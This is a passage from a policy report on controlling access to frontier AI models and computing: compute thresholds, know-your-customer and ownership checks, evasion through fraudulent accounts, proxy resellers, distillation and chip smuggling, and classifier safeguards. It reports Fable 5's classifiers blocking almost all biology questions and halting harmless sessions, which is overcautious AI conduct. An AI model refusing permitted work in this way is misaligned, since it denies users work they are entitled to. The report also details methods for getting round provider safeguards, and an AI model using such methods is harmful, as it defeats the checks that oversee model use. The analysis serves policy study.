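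That rule is the closest thing to a federal KYC requirement for AI computing now in force, because it makes exporters and data centres investigate their customers. It applies to chip exports, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese-owned company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the company's American provider to identify it. Sanctions and the catch-all controls still apply, but neither gives cloud companies a general duty to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS the power to close this gap if it became law.

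A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask their biggest customers for their identity and business purpose, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

Both the Biden order and the Diffusion Rule used 10^26 operations as a threshold. A cloud company can convert this into the units on its bills. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of what an Nvidia H100 can do in theory. Then:

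- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours ÷ 10,000 chips = about 6,900 hours, or 290 days

A developer that wanted to finish the run sooner would need more chips. Heim and Egan calculate that finishing in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. The table applies the same speed and price to four invented customers.

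| Customer | Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University studying training text | 64 | 30 | 46,000 | 6.6 × 10^22 | $230,000 |
| Start-up training a small chatbot | 2,000 | 60 | 2.9 million | 4.1 × 10^24 | $14 million |
| Laboratory with an efficient method | 20,000 | 90 | 43 million | 6.2 × 10^25 | $216 million |
| Laboratory with an ordinary method | 50,000 | 60 | 72 million | 1.04 × 10^26 | $360 million |

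The university could repeat its experiment 1,500 times without reaching the threshold. The main attraction of a quantity rule is that it exempts almost all research without anyone having to judge its purpose. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it.

If the Diffusion Rule had survived with its original threshold of 10^26 training operations, its control on model weights would have missed most of Anthropic's models of 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that in training, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that public estimates of their training computing had typically been too high.

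Kaplan was describing one company, and others may need more computing power to get the same results. But his statement fits a weakness that Egan and Heim recognised in 2023, when they wrote that better methods might require a lower threshold. If such methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 69 million chip-hours today would take 23 million next year and under 8 million the year after. A threshold reviewed every two years would then be about nine times too high by the end of each period.

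Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover both laboratories in the table and still exempt the start-up. It would also cover more companies that are far from the frontier, and more every year as chips get cheaper. Rules can also count different things. Biden's order counted the operations used to train one model, while a cloud company's bill counts everything the customer ran, including failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that the total can be two to four times the final run. A laboratory whose successful run took 5 × 10^25 operations could therefore reach a threshold of 10^26 on its bills without training a model that large.

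Counting total use is probably better for a rule about AI research, because developers need computing power for experiments as well as for final training runs. Kaplan described it as "perhaps the most important resource" for such research. A company that rents 20,000 chips all year is worth asking about even if it never trains a very large model. Total use would be a worse guide to whether a particular model is dangerous, because the company might be running an old model for millions of customers. Counting total use would also miss a company that divided its work among several providers, unless the providers compared records. Egan and Heim note that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing.

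### Regional and ownership limits on models

Model providers usually cannot see how many chips a customer has, so their checks focus on the customer's identity. Anthropic first restricted access by location and later by ownership as well. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that companies from places such as China were still using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries, and that their governments could legally compel them to share data or help intelligence services. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the new restriction covered companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

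The company restated these limits in a policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the changes clarify existing rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the limits apply to businesses headquartered or registered in an unsupported region, and to businesses controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there.

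The reference to control matters because ownership can run through several companies. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the Singapore reseller. The Shanghai company's indirect share of the reseller is 60% of 60%, or 36%, which is less than half. But it can outvote everyone else in the holding company, which can outvote everyone else in the reseller, so the Shanghai company controls both. Anthropic would need the shareholder records of both companies to discover this.

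Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also binds people who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers. Its stated focus is how people use Anthropic's products, but the regional limits depend almost entirely on who those people are. These limits bar a Chinese-owned maker of children's books from using Claude but not a rival laboratory in California.

Anthropic sometimes asks individual users for a government identity document and a live selfie. According to ID Tech's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, an outside company, Persona, checks and stores them. Anthropic can look at the records through Persona's system, for example when a user appeals, but does not keep its own copies.

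EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes how these checks went for some users with Chinese passports. One passed a check on 31 October, faced another on 12 November and lost the account. Others passed and kept theirs. These reports come from the users themselves, and Anthropic may have had evidence they didn't mention, such as connections from inside China. The passport probably didn't decide the outcome, because it shows a person's name and nationality, while the policy depends on where the person lives. A Chinese citizen in Toronto is allowed to use Claude. By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many checks it had run or how many accounts it had closed, so outsiders can't tell how often it makes mistakes.

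Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that banned users can appeal through a form and that people whose documents fail can try again. Anthropic decides the appeals itself. This process is probably adequate for an individual with a blurred photograph, but a company that disputes a finding about who controls it may need to present much more than fits on a form.

### OpenAI's approval of intermediaries

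OpenAI has concentrated on the services between it and the user. Since 20 November 2026, businesses have needed OpenAI's approval to give other people direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives the examples of model routers and AI gateways, which pass users' requests to one or more models. A shop that builds an OpenAI model into its own customer-service app does not need approval for that alone.

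OpenAI checks the service's safeguards against its own standards. The service must also investigate suspected misuse and act on it. So if the Singapore reseller wanted to sell direct access to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would examine the reseller, and the reseller would be responsible for watching its clients. Banks have a similar arrangement when they handle payments for other banks. The weakness in both cases is that the company at the top depends on checks made by a business that earns money from the customers it is checking.

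DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the change, describes an identifier that could reduce this dependence. An intermediary can attach a code to each client's requests, so OpenAI can record what each client asks for and how much, while the clients' names stay with the intermediary. If one client tries to misuse the model, OpenAI can act against that client alone. The commentary also attributes a commercial motive to OpenAI, because some intermediaries sell access below its own prices. Neither the commentary nor EconoTimes mentions a way for a service to appeal if OpenAI turns it down.

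### Trusted access and government-approved customers

A trusted-access scheme gives vetted customers capabilities that the provider withholds from the public. Examples include Project Glasswing and Anthropic's verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity. Anthropic decides which organisations the two verification programmes accept. An unsuccessful applicant can presumably reapply, but Anthropic would make that decision too.

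These programmes have an advantage over a similar one for AI research, because the applicant's profession is some evidence of its purpose. A vaccine laboratory has a record of published work and a safety committee. A security company can point to flaws it has found and reported. Such a history would be hard to invent for one application. However, it is evidence only about the organisation, and a dishonest employee of a respectable laboratory would benefit from the laboratory's reputation.

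Anthropic originally chose the Glasswing partners itself. It now consults the US government about Mythos 5, so an organisation outside the group may not know whether Anthropic or the government excluded it.

Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the US government also had to approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Miami Herald, the government's request to OpenAI came out of talks with the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* interprets this as a sign that the government's review of new models was less voluntary than its name suggested.

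The offices do not seem to have published the criteria they used to assess customers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the restriction was over by 8 July, but that a White House official denied the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying OpenAI did not need one. That position makes an appeal almost impossible, because a company that never received approval could not challenge a refusal if, officially, nobody had the power to refuse.

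Google also limited the initial release of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. By then, all three leading US developers had held back at least one model from the general public that year. A customer left out of such a release can usually do little but ask again or wait, which is a bigger problem if the limit lasts a year than if it lasts two weeks.

### When identity and quantity are enough

In all of these schemes, the checker can compare a name with a register, a share of ownership with a company's records, or a number of chips with a bill, but no comparable document shows a customer's purpose. The best available evidence is the customer's own statement, profession and behaviour. A university can therefore give its real name and an incomplete account of its plans without forging any documents.

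Identifying the customer correctly is enough to comply with rules about who the user is. Sanctions, the Entity List and Anthropic's ownership limits all forbid dealings with certain people, whatever their purpose. A customer's identity can also make its purpose nearly certain. IBM did not need to ask why a nuclear weapons laboratory wanted powerful computers. Similarly, if a rival laboratory asks for a pretraining pipeline under its own name, a provider can be fairly sure that the pipeline is for a competing frontier model. Barring the whole laboratory would be less fair, since its accountants may only want help with a spreadsheet. Considering the topic of the request along with the customer's identity would avoid most of that overreach.

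A rule can be based only on the amount of computing power a customer uses when the concern is the scale of the work, regardless of who does it. A government that wanted to control the pace of AI development could require cloud providers to report every customer renting more than 20,000 chips, without investigating the customers' motives. It would have to keep adjusting the threshold and write a separate rule for companies that own their chips.

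Neither kind of information would separate the university from a start-up that rents the same 64 chips to test an idea for a commercial model. At that scale, the start-up is unlikely to threaten anyone, so a sensible rule could ignore both customers. KYC may be more useful here for clearing people whom a classifier has stopped by mistake. The student who wants to split a model across eight chips could show Anthropic a cloud bill for eight chips. The bill would not rule out access to a larger cluster elsewhere, but it would be better evidence than the wording of the request.

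## Evasion: false identities, intermediaries and substitutes

A customer that can't pass a provider's checks can evade a control on use by hiding who it is, hiding what it is doing, or using a substitute. For example, a rival laboratory in California could buy access through a reseller in Singapore, present its pretraining pipeline as a university study, or use another model. Better know-your-customer checks may help against the first two methods, but they can't help against the third, because the laboratory never applies to the provider.

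Since February 2026, AI companies and governments have published a good deal of evidence about evasion. Most of it concerns distillation by Chinese developers, but some directly concerns AI research.

### False accounts and the companies that supply them

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the developers used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and pass on their customers' requests. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

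OpenAI gave a similar account to the House of Representatives' committee on China that month. In its memo, quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect the outputs of US models and of using intermediaries to hide where their requests came from. OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on US laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026).

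Anthropic's figures then grew quickly. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter in which the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives a total for Alibaba of over 151 million from May to July, or about 1.6 million a day. Alibaba may have stepped up its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

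Only Anthropic can count these exchanges, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. It has described its evidence, including IP addresses and request metadata, but outsiders can't check the attributions. Toner (2026), who served on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. There is little doubt that large campaigns took place, but the exact totals are less certain.

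Uren describes a grey market in which proxy services sell to Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as to AI developers. The market's suppliers produce false identity documents and, when those fail, recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. A live selfie can therefore show that a real person opened an account, but not who will use it.

### Ordinary requests with another purpose

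A distiller's individual requests can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers might also write. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Proxy services make this pattern harder to see by mixing in requests from unrelated customers.

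In its September report, Anthropic described a case in which the requests really were ordinary. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from users of its Kimi model to Claude, showed the users Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same.

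This is a serious problem for an end-use rule. The engineer who typed the question wanted working code and did not know Claude would see it. A provider that judged the engineer's purpose correctly would still have missed Moonshot's.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude for AI research, including work on model architecture and on its internal infrastructure for developing models. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to write training tasks and to score and filter training data. This is much closer to the pipeline request than distillation is. Anthropic says the campaigns targeted its Opus models, which answer frontier-development requests when Fable 5 does not, so the Fable 5 safeguard would have done little to stop this work. The limits on region and ownership should have stopped it, but the false accounts had already bypassed them.

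### The US advisory and the Chinese reply

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory of 8 September, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

Some details are hard to reconcile with this claim. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but those two US models still came out after the stated period.

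They also write that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days by then. That could be enough time to collect data for a last round of training, but hardly enough to make Fable 5 the foundation of the model.

China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property.

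Chinese commentators have offered a different defence. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He argues that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". The method is common, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate, but his argument doesn't address the complaint about false identities and stolen credit cards. Critics also call US companies hypocritical for training their own models on text taken from the internet without permission. That weakens the companies' moral case but doesn't affect whether their access rules work.

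### How much distillation explains

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a developer gained from them. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the roughly 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba has said it trained its Qwen3 models. However, developers use this kind of material late in training, when a small amount of good data can change a model's behaviour considerably.

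Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A laboratory with no training process for a skill can improve very quickly by copying a model that has the skill. Much of the other distillation is routine work, such as cleaning up existing data, that several companies' models could do. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends sanctions against the companies behind the campaigns but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much any campaign improved a model.

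The agencies' word "core" is therefore stronger than the published evidence supports. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers months of work on particular skills, especially programming and using software tools, but nobody has shown that they would be far behind without it. Showing this would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the accused companies could do with their own models.

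### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Export controls on chips have a longer record of evasion. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips over about eight months, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination.

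Prosecutions reveal only the smugglers who are caught, so estimates of total smuggling depend on indirect evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because reports of individual deals are incomplete and may overlap.

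The Financial Times took a narrower approach that year, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, that would be 20,000 chips, enough for a serious training run if one company had them all. But sellers may exaggerate to attract buyers, and the chips may have gone to many small customers.

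Just Security reports that a senior US official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time. Lawfare also says DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia chips, but notes that Chinese companies have access to older Nvidia chips too.

Other Chinese developers used chips that never entered China. They rented them from cloud companies in third countries, or carried their training data to data centres in South-East Asia. Washington often calls this evasion too, but unlike a smuggler, a company that rented chips in Malaysia before November 2026 was usually using a gap in the rules rather than breaking them. The rules controlled where the chips went but generally not who used them remotely. The company could still have broken the catch-all controls if the work was for a weapons programme.

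Smuggling and lawful rental need different remedies. More inspectors and heavier penalties might deter smugglers, but they would not affect lawful rental, which BIS needed its November 2026 rule to address. The US government itself opened another lawful route in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case.

Distillation does not always involve deception. Someone who opens accounts with stolen cards commits fraud, and someone who gives a false country breaks the provider's terms. But the US agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence. Moonshot could have run that model on its own machines without deceiving anyone.

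### How good the substitutes are

A target that gives up on the restricted model will use the best substitute it can get. For a Chinese company barred from all the leading US models, this may be an open-weight model, often a Chinese one. The most useful recent measurement of such a substitute is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for which the British and US government institutes tested K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights.

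Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 scored 32% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit 41 real flaws in widely used browser software, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

K3 did better on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

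The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so the gap was larger than an ordinary customer would have noticed. The benchmark score also has a wide margin of error. More importantly for AI research, both tests measure hacking ability, and a model that is poor at exploiting browsers can still write a good pretraining pipeline.

Most estimates of the general gap are in months. Just Security estimates that Chinese models have lagged by about seven months on average since 2023. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind. Both sides have released stronger models since July, so the gap may have changed.

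The laboratory in California has much better substitutes. It can buy access to OpenAI's or Google's models, subject to their contract terms, or accept an answer from the similarly capable Opus 5 when Fable 5 does not answer. A restriction by one provider may therefore hinder an American competitor very little, even if open-weight models are far behind.

### How much a block slows its target

A simple calculation shows how evasion and substitution combine. The inputs are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real target. Assume that the restricted model multiplies a laboratory's research speed by 1.5 and the best substitute multiplies it by 1.35. The block works 80% of the time, and the laboratory uses the restricted model for the other 20%. Its average speed is then:

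0.8 × 1.35 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.38

This is 8% slower than 1.5. A project that would have taken 12 months with the restricted model takes about 13.

In general, the slowdown is p × (1 − s/r), where p is the share of the time the block works, s is the speed with the substitute and r is the speed with the restricted model. The table shows the slowdown for different values of these inputs.

| Case | Restricted model | Substitute | Block works | Average speed | Slowdown |
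|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 | 1.35 | 80% | 1.38 | 8% |
| Perfect block | 1.5 | 1.35 | 100% | 1.35 | 10% |
| Block fails half the time | 1.5 | 1.35 | 50% | 1.43 | 5% |
| Nearly equal substitute | 1.5 | 1.45 | 80% | 1.46 | 3% |
| Weaker substitute | 1.5 | 1.2 | 80% | 1.26 | 16% |
| No useful substitute | 1.5 | 1.0 | 80% | 1.1 | 27% |
| Both models more powerful | 2.0 | 1.8 | 80% | 1.84 | 8% |

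The quality of the substitute matters most here. Stopping every evader would raise the slowdown only from 8% to 10%. If the substitute's speed fell from 1.35 to 1.2, the slowdown would double. The last row shows that the slowdown stays the same if the restricted model and the substitute improve together, so more powerful AI doesn't by itself make a block more effective.

The laboratory would lose three months on a one-year project, with the block still working 80% of the time, only if the substitute were worth no more than 1.125. This would require a much wider gap between the provider's model and the substitute than the starting case assumes. A provider might have such a lead just after a breakthrough, or if all the leading companies imposed the same restriction and left only open-weight models as substitutes.

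The calculation leaves out two things that favour the evader. First, the 80% must refer to the useful work the block prevents, which may be a much smaller share than the requests it stops. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of getting through, a laboratory that tries five times has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Second, the laboratory can use the access it does get to improve its substitute. If distillation raised the substitute from 1.35 to 1.42, the slowdown would fall from 8% to about 4%.

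It also leaves out the drawbacks of evasion, which favour the provider. A laboratory that keeps losing its accounts may lose work and staff time, and it may not trust a reseller with its code. These drawbacks could matter more than the 8% if the laboratory depends on an AI model all day.

### What an imperfect control can still do

Defenders of these controls can accept most of this and still argue that a control doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful, because it can make evasion more expensive, buy time and expose the people who break it. There is some evidence for each of these effects, though it is mixed.

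Zhipu's experience supports the argument about costs. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then collected similar material from Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff judged to be weaker.

Anthropic also reported in October that new protections had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest, according to EconoTimes. These are the company's own early results, and they don't show how much longer the distillers needed to train their models.

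Anyone who claims that the controls raise costs has to explain why grey-market access is so cheap. Uren reports that some Chinese users get access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price. If the controls had made access scarce, one would expect them to pay more. The discount is partly misleading, because some sellers secretly substitute a cheaper model, and others make money by selling their customers' conversations to AI developers.

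Chip controls are the best example of controls that delay a developer. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek significantly delayed V4 because it first tried to train the model on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek might have tried Huawei's chips for political reasons anyway, so the controls may not be the only cause of the delay.

Two kinds of evidence would strengthen the case for imperfect controls. Anthropic or an outside researcher could track what distillers pay for a given amount of usable data, including the cost of accounts they lose. A lasting rise after a new safeguard would be good evidence that the safeguard raises costs. To test whether safeguards cause delay, researchers could compare skills that providers protect with skills they don't. If safeguards work, Chinese models should fall further behind in hacking than in ordinary programming once the safeguards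 are in place. K3's results are consistent with this, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking.

Exposure is the easiest of the three benefits to document. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Whether exposure deters anyone depends on the penalties. Just Security argues that the companies face almost no consequences when caught, and proposes adding three of them to the Entity List and imposing financial sanctions if they continue. According to Uren, the Commerce Department was due in June to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the list, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

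## Verification: what can be learned about a customer's purpose

Nobody can observe a customer's purpose directly, so anyone who enforces an end-use rule has to infer it from what the customer declares, who the customer is, what its requests contain, and what it later builds. The table shows what a provider could learn about the pipeline request from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
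|---|---|---|
| Declaration ("this is for a study of training text") | What the customer has committed itself to | The customer may lie, change its plans, or not know its own client's plans |
| Identity (a university, a laboratory, a reseller) | Whether a rule names the customer, and what work it usually does | The customer may be a front, or an employee may have other plans |
| Requests (code, files, settings for a cluster) | What the customer is working on, and often how large the job is | The same code can serve a study or a product |
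| Later results (a training run, a paper, a product) | What became of the work | The customer may keep the results secret, or may have had other help |

A declaration proves little, but it gives the provider something to compare with the other evidence. Identity is usually better evidence, though it can be slow to check, as Anthropic found in June when it could not verify nationality in real time. Later results are often the best evidence, but they come too late for the provider to refuse its help. For example, the provider can be fairly sure what the pipeline was for once the rival laboratory has released its model.

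### Visits to foreign buyers

For exported goods, BIS can carry out an end-use check, which the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes as a visit to a foreign company to establish whether it is a reliable recipient and is following the rules. The visit can take place before BIS decides on a licence or after the goods arrive.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how the bureau checks the use of exported goods. A specialist searches shipping records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, then tells the foreign government or company that a check is coming. An officer visits, looks for the goods and collects evidence of how the company uses them. A supervisor rates the check favourable, unfavourable or, if the officer could not complete it, unverified.

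The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, but only 54 took place before the goods shipped. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, more than 500 for each advance check. For nearly all applications, officials had to rely on the declared use, the buyer's identity and whatever else the government knew.

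Officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill to station at least 20 of these officers abroad, put the existing number at 11. If that number did not change, each officer averaged about 150 checks in the year, or three a week, often in several countries.

It is hard to tell whether BIS now has more people for this work. GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, but Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that staff were leaving. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department in July that it had lost about 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, and she asked how many people had left BIS. BIS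 says it is greatly expanding its enforcement staff in 2026.

The results of the checks are also hard to interpret. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus, many on goods that might pass through other countries. Supervisors rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Because specialists choose shipments that look risky, the 6% rated unfavourable cannot be used to estimate how often buyers in general break the rules. No one knows how many of the 544 favourable ratings were wrong. The inspector general examined 157 checks, found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the case system, and concluded that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance.

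### Limits on checks in China

BIS needs a host government's cooperation to visit a company on its territory. Some applications for a licence to send listed goods to China, including those for goods worth more than $50,000, require the importer to obtain an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry. These statements help US officials arrange visits, but they are weaker as evidence of purpose because the United States often worries that the Chinese state itself will benefit from the goods.

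In October 2022 BIS put more pressure on companies and governments that delay checks. The South China Morning Post reports that a company on BIS's Unverified List would move to the stricter Entity List if its government's lack of cooperation prevented a check for 60 days. An unnamed source told the newspaper that US export officials in Beijing soon became much busier.

Official figures are consistent with this. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 62 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2022 and 238 in fiscal year 2023. China also lifted most of its Covid restrictions in fiscal year 2023, so the new rule may explain only part of the increase.

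Over five years BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for a check, out of about 9.35 million exports, or roughly one in 14,600. The total seems to include ordinary goods that nobody had reason to check, so BIS probably selected a larger share of the sensitive ones.

More seriously, the inspector general found that 99 checks BIS had approved were still open in the case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out, on goods worth $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on the internal watch list that triggers closer examination of future licence applications. BIS management learned of these problems only from the audit. Good evidence about a customer is therefore of little use unless it reaches the people who decide on the next sale.

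### Inspections of exported computers

An inspector who visits a vacuum pump can learn a good deal about how it is used, because it stays connected to the equipment it serves. A visit reveals less about the use of a computer, which can run a weather forecast while the inspector is in the room and a weapons simulation that night. The United States faced this problem in the 1990s, when Congress required the Commerce Department to check every computer above a set speed that US companies exported to about 50 countries of concern.

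GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that in the first year companies exported 390 of these computers and officials completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%. They checked one of the 191 sent to China. Another 105 had left the United States before June 1998, when China first agreed to such visits, and 82 more lacked the Chinese certificate that the agreement required.

The inspectors recorded the computer's serial number and location, asked who could use it remotely, and looked for signs of military ownership. They also checked whether the security was too strict for a commercial building. The department rated all 104 checks favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export. In another case, still under investigation at the time, the department found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.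 The checks could help to find a computer that had gone to the wrong owner.

The visits were much worse at showing what the right owner did with the computer. In 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* concluded that the visits, as officials traditionally made them, did not verify end use. Staff at Energy Department laboratories told GAO that it is easy to conceal how a computer is used, and the visiting officials had no computer-specific training. Experts could have learned more by analysing the computer's internal data, but GAO expected this to be costly and intrusive.

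For closer monitoring, some export licences could require the buyer to let inspectors examine the computer's logs, visit at short notice or monitor it remotely. But Commerce officials said that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. GAO's finding is therefore good evidence about the inspections that took place, but it doesn't prove that more thorough ones would have failed.

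GAO also found gaps in the exporters' records. One company listed the end use of several computers as "resale", which did not identify the final users. A model provider that accepted the same answer from the reseller in Singapore would learn just as little.

The Commerce Department predicted in 1999 that faster and cheaper computers would soon make it impossible to check every machine, but GAO noted that the department had no analysis to support this. Exporters still had special reporting duties for some powerful computers in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *High performance computers*.

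### What classifiers can see

The provider of a hosted model already has something close to the internal data that the inspectors lacked. But no staff could read millions of requests, so providers use classifiers to decide which ones to stop or examine.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds a classifier. Staff write rules that separate allowed content from restricted content, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. They use the rules to develop training data, train a small model on it, and check that the model still catches restricted requests while letting more harmless ones through. They set the boundary cautiously, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

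A classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a restricted one (a false negative). Developers measure its coverage, the share of restricted requests it catches, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A stricter boundary usually improves coverage and reduces precision. To improve both, developers have to make the classifier better at distinguishing restricted requests from harmless ones.

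Sometimes the text of a request doesn't show whether its purpose is harmful. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. People who want to cause harm can present their work as research of this kind, and a classifier that recognises the topic perfectly might still fail to distinguish them from honest scientists.

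### Published evidence on errors

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it prioritized its classifiers' coverage over their precision. Anthropic explained in the system card that this allowed it to launch sooner, and promised to improve precision later. At first the model blocked almost all biology questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

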